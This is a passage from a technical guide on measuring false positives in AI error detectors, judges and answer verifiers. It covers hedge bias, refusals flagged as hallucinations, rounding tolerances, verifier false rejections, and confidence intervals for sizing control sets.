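The mix of hedges and confident wording can also vary with language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of the certainty markers GPT-4o used in Japanese weakened the claim, while 80% of those it used in Mandarin strengthened it. A detector that reacts to hedges would probably raise more false alarms on Japanese text than on Mandarin, so a control set in one language may not predict how the detector behaves in another.

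### Judges that mark down uncertainty

Language models that grade answers can make the same mistake. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, an early test of this. The researchers took two AI systems' answers to 2,000 factual questions and had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the content. People then checked and corrected the edited answers. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade.

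The table shows results for two of the judges on GPT-4's 844 correct and 156 wrong answers. The first two columns are false-positive rates and the last two are recall, where "positive" means a wrong answer.

| Judge | Correct answers rejected, no hedge | Correct answers rejected, with hedge | Wrong answers rejected, no hedge | Wrong answers rejected, with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
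| Llama-3-70B | 5.2% | 8.2% | 67.9% | 76.2% |

Adding a hedge made the smaller judge reject far more answers, both correct and wrong. Its recall almost doubled, but it became slightly worse at telling the two apart, as the gap between recall and the false-positive rate shrank from 41.8 to 35.0 points. A tester who looked only at wrong answers would have missed this and might have concluded that hedges help the judge find errors.

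The added phrases affected all five judges in the study, including GPT-4o, but had less effect on larger models. Human judges did not show this bias. Phrases expressing confidence also lowered the smaller judge's accuracy on correct answers, but only by 4.9 points.

EMBER's hedged correct answers resemble the needless hedge in the set of four, not the calibrated one. The judge is given the reference answer, so the fact is settled, and a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" adds only doubt. A vagueness detector could reasonably flag these answers. But the judges had to decide whether the answers were correct, and the hedge doesn't affect that.

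Newer studies also find that confident wording influences judges, but few of them isolate the effect of a hedge on a sound answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interview answers and gave hedged ones an average of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. Interview questions have no reference answer, so this gap measures a preference and cannot be converted into a false-positive rate. Three methods of reducing the bias helped overall, but some models kept their bias or became more biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve possible biases, including assertive wording, and found that most judges were susceptible to a wide range of them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) still relies on the EMBER paper for the claim that judges penalize uncertainty.

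A test for "confidence bias" may contain no hedges. In an example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the correct answer is labeled "hedged" but states without qualification that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death. The wrong answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that they keep growing. This pair can show whether confident wording makes a judge accept a false claim. Testing whether a hedge makes the judge reject a true claim would require a hedge in the correct answer.

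### Refusals and omissions

A detector can also raise a false alarm when an answer admits not knowing or leaves something out. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) reports both kinds of false alarm in tests of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Three language models answered 2,989 questions using medical guideline passages known to be relevant. Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations, then marked each answer as a pass or a fail.

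GPT-5 reviewed every answer that Lynx had marked as failing and sorted the failures by cause. An answer counted as unfaithful if it contradicted the passages or made a medical claim that they didn't support. Refusals and omissions didn't count, because they contain no invented claims. The table gives the results for each model with its original prompt and with a revised prompt that told it to give concrete advice before referring a patient elsewhere.

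| Model and prompt | Unfaithful | Omission | Refusal | Unfaithful share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 79 | 63 | 27 | 47% |
| Gemma 4, revised | 99 | 26 | 7 | 75% |
| Gemma 3n, original | 187 | 47 | 14 | 75% |
| Gemma 3n, revised | 193 | 30 | 103 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, original | 75 | 9 | 1 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, revised | 111 | 8 | 0 | 93% |

Ren puts Lynx's precision at 0.36 to 0.57, lower than most of the shares in the last column. The counts leave out a small group of unclear cases, but these are too few to explain the whole gap. Still, both sets of figures show that many of the answers Lynx flagged contained nothing invented.

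Unfaithful answers were rare, so Lynx could have low precision despite a low false-positive rate. With the original prompt, Lynx wrongly flagged 90 of Gemma 4's answers for omissions or refusals. If nearly all the answers it passed were faithful, those 90 were only about 3% of the faithful answers. The revised prompt made Gemma 4 refuse and omit less, which raised the share of flagged answers that were unfaithful from 47% to 75%, even though Lynx had not changed.

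These figures do not give Lynx's false-positive rate on refusals, which also requires the number of refusals it passed. A control family of justified refusals would show how many it flags and how many it passes. For example, the question could ask for a drug dose and the passages could describe the drug without giving a dose, making "The guidelines provided do not state a dose" the right answer. In the matched positive, the answer would state a dose anyway.

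Other judges have confused refusals with errors. Ren rejected a general model, gpt-oss-120b, for the same job because it labeled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Human raters made a similar mistake in *Wrong with Confidence*. Many replies only asked for missing information, such as which team the user meant, and the raters marked most of these as incorrect although their instructions called for "abstained". Their high agreement did not reveal the mistake because both raters made it. Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies and changed the labels of 247.

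### Does a hedge excuse a false claim?

Researchers disagree about whether a hedged false statement is a defect. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) note that the field has no single working definition of hallucination. They propose counting as hallucinations only statements "presented without qualifying language" that an expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. The EMBER paper and *Wrong with Confidence* instead judge whether the content is correct regardless of any hedge. In one EMBER item, an answer that converts 5 seconds to 500 milliseconds is still wrong even though the writer admits to not being completely certain.

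Whether hedged wrong answers count as errors can change a result considerably. Of the answers that Sadi and colleagues counted as wrong, 24.7% had a hedge. If those no longer counted as errors, the overall error rate would fall from about 44% to about 33%, and a detector's correct flags on them would become false positives.

The case for the narrower definition is that a plain statement presents a guess as a fact. Norman and colleagues give the example of a doctor-like answer that names one possible diagnosis and adds that the symptoms could also point to another. If the second diagnosis is correct, the answer wasn't a mistake. The main objection is that a developer could reduce the hallucination count to zero by adding "may" to every sentence. Norman and colleagues write of using qualifying language "appropriately", but their formal definition doesn't include that condition. One of their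 examples, advice to consult a healthcare provider, could accompany any medical claim, regardless of the evidence.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the label includes the evidence. A hedged statement can pass if the evidence leaves the claim open, but should be flagged if the evidence rules it out. "The new layout may have raised sales" is an accurate account of the Halden Tools records, even if a later experiment proves that the layout had no effect. "Sales may have fallen in some of the shops" is wrong, because the records show a rise in every shop.

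A tester can add this second kind of sentence to the set as a fifth item. For a detector of factual errors, it is a positive under the EMBER rule and a negative under Norman and colleagues' definition. Reporting it separately lets readers apply either definition.

### How firm may a claim be?

Reviewers can disagree about how firmly a statement may be worded, even when the evidence is available. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found this in *One note in three*, which examined 565 medical notes by three commercial AI scribes, programs that write up a consultation between doctor and patient. A language model proposed possible errors, and 5,898 of them went to a panel of models told to reject any it defensibly could.

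One category was "plans or possibilities written as done or definite". In one case, the doctor still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG), but the note recorded it as done. In another, the doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, but the note listed both as prescribed. These are natural overclaims, because the scribe left out uncertainty that was in the conversation.

The panel confirmed 25 of the 552 candidates in this category (4.5%), the lowest share of any category, compared with 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses and measurements. Fox and colleagues explain the difference by how easily a reviewer can check the claim. Reviewers have to use judgment to decide how firmly a statement may be worded, whereas a dose is either right or wrong.

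That judgment depended heavily on the instructions. Fox and colleagues had one of the panel's models judge 1,295 of the candidates again, drawn from all categories, with the same evidence but a more lenient standard for accepting an error. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. It confirmed at least 63% in every category with at least 20 candidates in this sample, including plans written as done.

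A tester shouldn't assume that a rejected candidate is a sound statement and use it as a near-miss control. Two clinicians looked at 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors. This suggests that the rejected group contains real defects, but the evidence is weak because the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw and may have been inclined to accept any flag.

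A specific written rule would help here too, for example that a note may record a test as done only if someone in the consultation says it took place. A reviewer could then settle the ECG case by reading the transcript. The near-miss control would be a note that records the ECG as planned, and the matched positive would record it as done.

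## When does correct arithmetic look wrong?

Correct arithmetic looks wrong when a checker does a different calculation from the writer's. The checker may use rounded figures where the writer used exact ones, or take a percentage of the wrong amount. Disputes over arithmetic are easier to settle than disputes over how firmly a claim may be worded, but the tester still has to state which figures went into the calculation and how the text rounded them.

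### Seven control families

The examples in the table are invented.

| Family | Near-miss control (correct) | Matched positive (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded parts | The three regions brought in 33.3%, 33.3% and 33.3% of all sales. | The three regions brought in 33.3%, 33.3% and 33.2% of all sales. |
| Percentage points and per cent | The share of late orders rose from 12% to 15%, an increase of 25%. | The share of late orders rose from 12% to 15%, an increase of 25 percentage points. |
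| Changing base | The price fell by 20% and then rose by 25%, back to where it started. | The price fell by 20% and then rose by 20%, back to where it started. |
| Unit or format | The job took 1.5 hours, or 90 minutes. | The job took 1.5 hours, or 150 minutes. |
| Equivalent expression | Of the 36 orders, 12 arrived late, or one in three. | Of the 36 orders, 12 arrived late, or one in four. |
| Restated figure | The company first reported revenue of £50 million for 2024, then corrected it to £48 million. Revenue of £60 million in 2025 was 25% above the corrected figure. | The company first reported revenue of £50 million for 2024, then corrected it to £48 million. Revenue of £60 million in 2025 was 20% above the corrected figure. |
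| Quoted number | The pupil wrongly wrote that 7 × 8 = 54. | The pupil correctly wrote that 7 × 8 = 54. |

Some of the wrong versions look more natural than the correct ones. A checker that adds percentages flags the correct price sentence because the sum is +5%, and passes the wrong one because the sum is 0%. The wrong version actually leaves the price 4% below where it started, because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96.

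A rise from 12% to 15% is an increase of 3 percentage points, or a 25% increase, because 3 is a quarter of 12. If the words "percentage points" appeared only in positives, a detector could learn to flag them, so the second family needs another pair of items. The tester can add "an increase of 3 percentage points" as a control and "an increase of 3%" as its positive.

Restated figures accounted for 31% of the false positives in FinGround. A checker that uses the £50 million in the original accounts, instead of the restated figure, will calculate a 20% rise and flag the correct 25%.

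### How far can rounded parts miss their total?

Rounding to one decimal place moves a number by at most 0.05. Three rounded percentages that make up a whole can therefore add up to 99.9, 100.0 or 100.1, but a total of 99.8 means at least one is wrong.

Correctly rounded percentages often don't add up to exactly 100.0. If the digits lost in rounding are evenly spread, three shares add up to 100.0 in 75% of cases, and ten shares in only 43%. A checker that requires a total of 100.0 would therefore flag more than half of correct ten-part breakdowns.

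Ten rounded shares can miss 100 by up to 0.4, but 99.7% of correct breakdowns stay within 0.2. A checker that allows 0.4 will never flag a correct breakdown for its total, but it will pass many wrong ones. A limit of 0.2 wrongly flags 0.3% of correct breakdowns but catches errors that move the total by 0.3 or 0.4.

Rounding the total as well can add up to another 0.05 to the gap. For the two revenue figures of Halden Tools, the largest possible gap is therefore 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so rounding can explain the printed total of £4.6 million but not a total of £4.8 million.

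### A worked example

Suppose a company's revenue rises from £41.7 million to £46.3 million, both rounded to one decimal place. The growth calculated from these figures is 46.3 / 41.7 − 1, or 11.03%, which a report would print as 11.0%.

The unrounded revenue could lie anywhere from 41.65 to 41.75 in the earlier year and from 46.25 to 46.35 in the later one. Growth is lowest when the earlier figure is as high as possible and the later one as low as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

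Lowest growth = 46.25 / 41.75 − 1 = 10.78%

Highest growth = 46.35 / 41.65 − 1 = 11.28%

Any printed figure from 10.8% to 11.3% could therefore be correct. For example, if revenue rose from £41.652 million to £46.346 million, growth calculated from these exact figures is 11.27%, which rounds to 11.3%.

Suppose a checker recalculates growth from the printed revenue and allows a relative error of 0.5%. Half a per cent of 11.03 is about 0.055, so the checker accepts only values between 10.98% and 11.09%. It flags the correct 11.3%. Of the six printed values that could be correct, it passes only 11.0%.

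The tester can derive a better tolerance from the rounding:

1. Divide the largest rounding error by each figure. This gives 0.05 / 41.7 = 0.120% and 0.05 / 46.3 = 0.108%.
2. Add the two, because in a division the relative errors add up, to a close approximation. The sum is 0.228%.
3. Multiply by the ratio of the two figures, 1.110. The growth rate can be off by about 0.25 percentage points.
4. Add the rounding error of the printed growth rate, 0.05 points, which makes 0.30 points.

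For an earlier figure x, a later figure y, a largest rounding error h in each, and a largest rounding error k in the printed result, the formula is

Tolerance = (y / x) × (h / x + h / y) + k.

The checker then accepts anything within 0.30 points of 11.03%, which means the printed values from 10.8% to 11.3%.

This tolerance is 2.7% of the growth rate, but 2.7% doesn't suit other figures. If revenue had risen from 41.7 to 42.0, the calculated growth would be 0.72%, and the true growth could be anywhere from 0.48% to 0.96%. The uncertainty is still about a quarter of a percentage point, but it is now a third of the growth rate. A single relative tolerance is therefore too strict for small changes or too loose for large ones.

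Coarse rounding makes the range much wider. If the shares of 12% and 15% in the table were rounded to whole numbers, the increase could be anything from 16% to 35%. The tester should state in the item that such shares are exact.

### What does a wider tolerance cost?

A wider tolerance produces fewer false flags but more missed errors. The table compares four tolerances on the worked example's growth rates, which are printed to one decimal place.

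| Tolerance around 11.03% | Possibly correct values flagged (of 6) | Impossible values passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the growth rate | 5 | 0 |
| 0.30 percentage points (derived) | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of the growth rate | 0 | 5 |
| 10% of the growth rate | 0 | 16 |

A common mistake is to divide the increase by the later revenue instead of the earlier one, which gives 9.9%. The check only just catches this, because the lowest value the 10% tolerance allows is 9.93%.

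Even the derived tolerance misses some errors. If the exact growth is 11.27% and the report prints 10.8%, a checker cannot catch the mistake from the printed revenue figures alone. A checker with access to the exact revenue should use it and allow only 0.05 percentage points for rounding the result, so the tester must decide which figures the checker receives. If the company's records contain only 41.7 and 46.3, a report has no basis for printing 11.3%, and a checker for unsupported figures should flag it.

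Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured the errors caused by a tolerance that ignores where the numbers come from. The study tested answer verifiers, programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. An arithmetic checker also ends with this comparison, but it calculates the reference answer itself.

One verifier allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which amounts to 1 or more once the correct value reaches 10,000. Xin gave it 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. It rejected all 1,081 with a correct value below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% doesn't show this abrupt change. If a report gives a company 12,001 employees and the records list 12,000, this verifier will accept the report's figure. Headcounts are exact, so their tolerance should be zero.

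Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places has the opposite weakness. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) describes a verifier for scientific questions. Its written instructions treat two answers as equal if they match after rounding to two decimal places, as 2.909 and 32/11 do. Taken literally, this rule would also treat 0.001 and 0.004 as equal. The instructions also accept "16" for "16km", which is reasonable when an exam question has already fixed the unit, but in a report the missing unit could be a defect.

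### The same value in a different form

Xin's main experiment tested correct answers in unusual forms. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers using rules that cannot change the value, such as replacing a fraction with an equivalent one or adding a full stop. Every rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a false positive in the sense used here, and nobody has to label the items by hand.

The four verifiers failed to accept between 4.8% and 46.2% of the rewritten answers. The lowest rate came from a simple program that tidies up the text before comparing it, and the highest came from one configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used library. Another configuration of Math-Verify failed to accept 20.1%, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. A benchmark score can therefore depend on a setting that few papers report.

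The fourth verifier, which uses a relative tolerance, crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers and accepted all the others. Its false-positive rate is 12.7% if the developer treats a missing verdict as a flag and 0% if not, so a tester should report missing verdicts separately.

The verifiers were weak on different kinds of rewritten answers. The text-tidying program rejected only 4.4% of correct answers with changed spacing or punctuation, but 25.4% of those that switched between fractions and decimals and 35.1% of those with rewritten square roots. The second configuration of Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of the answers with changed spacing or punctuation and 0.2% of those with rewritten square roots. A test with only spacing and punctuation changes would therefore rank these two verifiers in the opposite order from a test with only rewritten square roots.

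Real answers produce a different mix of problems. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and checked them with Prime Verifier, a rule-based program. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models reviewed these and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct.

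The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's summary describes it as a share of all the model's responses. So 38.5% of the verifier's flags were false, and its precision was about 61.5%. Its false-positive rate was probably much lower than 38.5%. If the verifier accepted the rest of roughly a million answers, and nearly all of those were right, the rate was about 10%.

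Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 answers by hand and found one that was wrong. They did not check the rejected answers that the two models disagreed on, so the true number of false flags may be higher.

Most of these false flags came from wording, such as ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. In Xin's test, by contrast, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of one Math-Verify configuration. Both the verifiers and the items differ between the tests. Xin's rules produced many spacing changes, and none of them reworded an answer.

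False flags also slow down training. Developers use verifiers to reward a model's correct answers, and the model learns nothing from a problem if the verifier rejects all its attempts. In an experiment with 5,000 hard problems, Prime Verifier rejected all eight of the model's attempts on about 50% of the problems early in training. According to the language models, all eight were actually wrong on about 35%.

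Graders that follow written instructions can handle simple changes of form. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a test of a grader instructed to accept any answer with the same value or meaning. It accepted all 57 correct answers with extra punctuation, added zeros, changed spacing or different notation, and rejected all 36 whole-number answers that were off by one. With only 57 correct answers tested, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 6%. The test also did not include paraphrased answers, which caused Prime Verifier the most trouble.

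### When the format triggers the flag

A checker can flag a correct amount if it doesn't check the value. The detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* looks for invented amounts by searching for a currency sign or code next to a number. It caught 87 of 88 invented amounts, but 6 of its 7 false positives were faithful figures, because the search matches copied and invented amounts alike.

A second rule, for large amounts without a currency sign, wrongly flagged only 2 of 53 sound items but missed 34 of 73 invented amounts. Both sets of counts leave out cases on which the two human labelers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. A better check would convert every amount to a plain number and look for that number in the source. A near-miss control for this check could restate "12,000 thousand dollars" in the source as "$12 million", and the matched positive could change it to "$21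 million".

Numbers that nobody calculates with can also trigger a checker. It could flag "Take the 12 or the 15 bus to stop 28" because 12 and 15 add up to 27, but the sentence contains no arithmetic. An undated test log, *Goal B3 Independent Hard-Negative Summary*, covers 10,200 items on which a system should not start a calculation. They include 1,200 with quoted arithmetic, 1,200 with an instruction not to compute, and 2,400 with tables, logs, code or invoices. The log records no false starts, but these are the developer's own counts. They also don't give a false-positive rate for an arithmetic checker, because the system decides when to calculate and doesn't check output for errors. The categories would still be a useful starting point for a control family.

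### True claims with approximate numbers

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, edited the numbers in real claims that fact-checkers had already judged. Three kinds of edit keep a true claim true:

- writing digits as words, such as "twelve" for "12"
- rounding, such as "about 1000 dollars" for "1,025 dollars"
- giving a range, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for "25 percent"

Each true edit has a matched false one, such as "between 30 and 40 percent" for 25 percent. Language models judged whether each claim was true, given its evidence. The table converts the results for prompts without worked examples into the share of true claims that the model did not accept (the first four columns of figures) and recall on the false ranges (the last column).

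| Model | Original | In words | Rounded | Range | False ranges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 20.2% | 39.3% | 56.1% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 28.5% | 28.2% | 31.8% | 38.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 19.7% | 31.2% | 44.7% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5 | 23.9% | 23.0% | 24.7% | 26.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.6% | 7.0% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 75.0% |

Writing the number in words made little difference to most models, but ranges more than tripled the false-positive rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 rejected about a quarter of the true claims in every form, so the form of the number was not its main problem. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest false-positive rate on ranges but also missed a quarter of the false range claims, which suggests it was simply more lenient. The original column covers 260 claims and the edited columns cover between 170 and 213, so differences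 of a few points mean little.

Some of the rejected ranges are debatable. If the evidence gives exactly 25 percent, "between 20 and 30 percent" is true but vaguer than it needs to be, like the needless hedge in the previous section. A tester who wants only arithmetic errors flagged should say so in the prompt.

Warning the models about false edits made this problem worse. When Aarnes and Setty added examples of such edits to the prompt, Qwen3-32B caught 89.4% of false ranges, up from 80.3%, but it also rejected 55.6% of true ranges, up from 37.8%. The models' written reasoning also became stricter about numbers. One claim had $330,000 where the evidence had $300,000. A model dismissed this as a minor discrepancy under the original prompt but treated it as an error under the new one.

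### Solutions without an error

Some checkers read a whole worked solution and look for the first wrong step. If every solution in the test contained an error, a checker could do well by always reporting one. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, therefore includes solutions with no errors, for which the checker should report that every step is correct.

ProcessBench scores a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and error-free solutions. A model that is right on 90% of the faulty solutions and 50% of the error-free ones scores 64%, and one that reports an error in every solution scores zero. The labels also need checking, because some solutions listed as correct contain real errors, as Huang and colleagues found with proofs.

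More recent figures show that verifiers still reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the verifiers used to train language models. Rule-based verifiers rejected on average 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and a language model rejected 16.2%.

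The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which scores solutions to mathematics problems, rejected 98.0% of wrong responses (its recall as an error detector) but also 39.2% of correct ones (its false-positive rate). The recall may be overstated, because the researchers produced the wrong responses by corrupting correct ones, and such errors can be easier to spot than a model's own.

Gupta and Joshi take these rates from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which works out how they affect training. With a perfect verifier, the average reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones both shrink that difference, here to 1 − 0.020 − 0.392 = 0.588, which equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Nearly all of the reduction comes from rejecting correct answers.

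The difficulty of a problem can matter more than the form of the answer. One verifier in the review, used without a reference answer, rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. A tester who drew error-free solutions only from easy problems would conclude that the verifier almost never raises a false alarm. The controls should therefore cover the same range of difficulty as the work the checker will be used on, and testers should report a separate false-positive rate for each level.

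## How many controls are enough, and how should the counts be reported?

The number of controls a tester needs depends on the claim. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 14% of a family, 20 controls are enough if the detector flags none of them. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 controls, again with no flags. Both numbers assume that every control comes from a separate source.

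The basic result is a raw count for each control family, such as "12 of 60 flagged". A percentage alone is not enough, because 0% could mean 0 of 5 or 0 of 5,000.

### How easy items lower a pooled rate

Easy benign controls lower the pooled rate, as the weighted sum given earlier shows, and make it look more certain. Suppose a contradiction checker wrongly flags 12 of 60 headcount pairs with different dates, or 20%, and passes 540 easy benign controls. The pooled rate is 12 of 600, or 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 3.5%. The interval for the 60 headcount pairs alone is 11.8% to 31.8%.

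A report should also state whether its average gives equal weight to each solution or to each task, even when the two results are close, as they are in *VerifierBench*. There, the checking programs written by the model GPT-6-astra accepted 64.6% of valid solutions when each solution had equal weight and 67.4% when each task did.

### Two intervals for a count

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates compatible with the observed count. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

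The textbook version, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p = x/n is the observed rate. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in tests of detectors. With 0 flags its width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the detector never errs. Two other intervals avoid this problem.

The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. For an observed count x, the lower limit is the true rate at which a count of x or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true rate at which a count of x or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

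The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error comes from the true rate being considered. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²).

Because z² is nearly 4, the centre of the interval is about (x + 2) / (n + 4), as if the tester had seen two more flags and two more passes.

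| Flagged | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 2 of 20 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 12 of 60 | 9.9% to 30.1% | 11.8% to 31.8% | 10.8% to 32.3% |

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommended the Wilson interval as one of two good choices for small samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared the methods in simulations. With fewer than 50 items and a true rate close to 100%, the Wald interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The same holds close to 0%, because swapping flags and passes mirrors the interval around 50%.

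Clopper–Pearson intervals always reached at least 95% coverage in these simulations, but they are a little wider than Wilson intervals. Either is a reasonable choice. Clopper–Pearson suits a test where the tester must not understate the upper limit, and it has a simple form when the count is zero.

### What zero flags can show

If a detector's true false-positive rate is p and the controls are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound U is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

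(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so U is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for the upper end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the bound becomes about 3.7/n.

| Flagged | One-sided upper bound | Two-sided upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 0 of 54 | 5.4% | 6.6% |
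| 0 of 91 | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 0 of 299 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Qiu and colleagues report 0 of 54 for NEI-CAP and give 6.6% as a limit on recall, not on the false-positive rate. The study by Sadowski and Chudziak included 91 clean tax cases.

A report should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided, because people mix them up. The AI code-review study *We Fixed the Scorer First* found 0 wrong claims in 178 and gives a rule-of-three value of about 2.1%. But the rule of three gives 3/178, or 1.7%, which is the one-sided bound, and 2.1% is the two-sided bound.

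A count of zero is even harder to interpret when it is reported without a bound. *Contradiction recall ladder data* compares how well people and programs find known contradictions, and gives raw counts with Wilson intervals. One program found 5 of 23, with an interval from about 10% to 42%. A human reader found 0 of 7, reported without an interval. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound for 0 of 7 is 41%, so the reader may have been as good as the program.

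### Choosing the number in advance

Putting the one-sided bound below 1% takes 299 clean passes, the smallest whole number n for which 0.99ⁿ < 0.05. A two-sided bound takes 368. Putting the one-sided bound below 0.1% takes 2,995, a figure that *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives for false alarms on human-written documents.

A detector that meets the 1% limit can still fail such a test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 controls without a flag. With one flag, the tester would need 473 controls to keep the one-sided bound below 1%. A tester who expects a few false alarms should therefore plan a larger set from the start.

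The tester should also fix the number of controls before seeing any results. Someone who keeps adding controls until the bound looks good will stop when the results happen to be favorable, and the formula doesn't account for that. Tests that may stop early need a sequential method, which is designed for repeated looks at the data.

If the purpose is to estimate a rate, the size depends on how exact the estimate must be. Anglin's sample sizes for 95% intervals (the Agresti–Coull kind, a simpler relative of Wilson's) imply the following numbers:

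| Expected false-positive rate | Controls for ±5 points | Controls for ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 314 |
| 10% | 145 | 562 |
| 20% | 245 | 983 |

These numbers apply to each family separately. A set of 145 controls divided evenly among five families has only 29 in each, too few to give an estimate this precise for any one family.

Suppose a developer requires a false-positive rate of at most 5%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a rule with three outcomes, based on the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. The detector meets the limit if the whole interval is at or below 5% and breaks it if the whole interval is above 5%. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. A detector with 0 false positives in 91 controls meets the limit, and one with 12 in 60 breaks it. Both 0 in 54 and 2 in 20 are undetermined, so the tester needs a new and larger set of controls before making a claim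 either way.

### Variants and repeated runs

All these formulas assume that each control provides independent information. Near-miss controls often don't provide it, because testers make several from one source. Suppose a tester writes four headcount controls from each of 30 company reports by changing the dates, figures or wording, making 120 controls in total. If a detector misreads the way one report names its departments, it may flag all four of that report's controls for the same reason.

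The standard correction is the design effect,

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of items per source and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of all variation in the results that lies between sources. At ρ = 0, variants of one source are no more alike than items from different sources. At ρ = 1, the detector gives the same verdict on every variant of a source.

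With four variants per source and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 120 items count as 120 / 2.5 = 48 independent ones. More variants would help very little, because 30 sources at ρ = 0.5 can never count as more than 30 / 0.5 = 60 items, however many variants each has. Using 120 sources with one item each would give 120 independent items.

Even a low correlation matters when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the effect for test prompts built from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts count as about 290 independent ones.

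*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, used 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

The checking programs in *VerifierBench* were even more uniform in how they treated valid solutions to the same task. In one batch, GPT-6-astra wrote 222 programs, each for a different task. Of these, 123 accepted every valid solution, 76 accepted none and only 23 accepted some but not all. The 1,566 valid solutions therefore provide little more information about false rejections than one solution per task would.

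Repeated runs on one item raise the same problem. Sadowski and Chudziak ran each model three times on the 91 clean tax cases. If a tester counted 273 clean results as independent, the two-sided bound would fall from 4.0% to 1.3% without any new cases. Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a detector gives the same verdict each time.

### Intervals for clustered controls

Anglin adjusts the interval in two steps. The first replaces the number of items with the effective number, here 48. The second reduces the effective number because 30 sources give only a rough estimate of how much sources vary. This step multiplies it by (1.96 / t)², where t is the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with 29 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sources. Since t is 2.045, the effective number falls to about 44.

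If the detector flags 12 of the 120 items (10%), the Wilson interval is 5.8% to 16.7% when the tester treats the items as independent, and 4.1% to 22.3% after both adjustments. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, intervals with only the first adjustment contained the true rate 93.0% of the time. Adding the second raised this to 94.7%.

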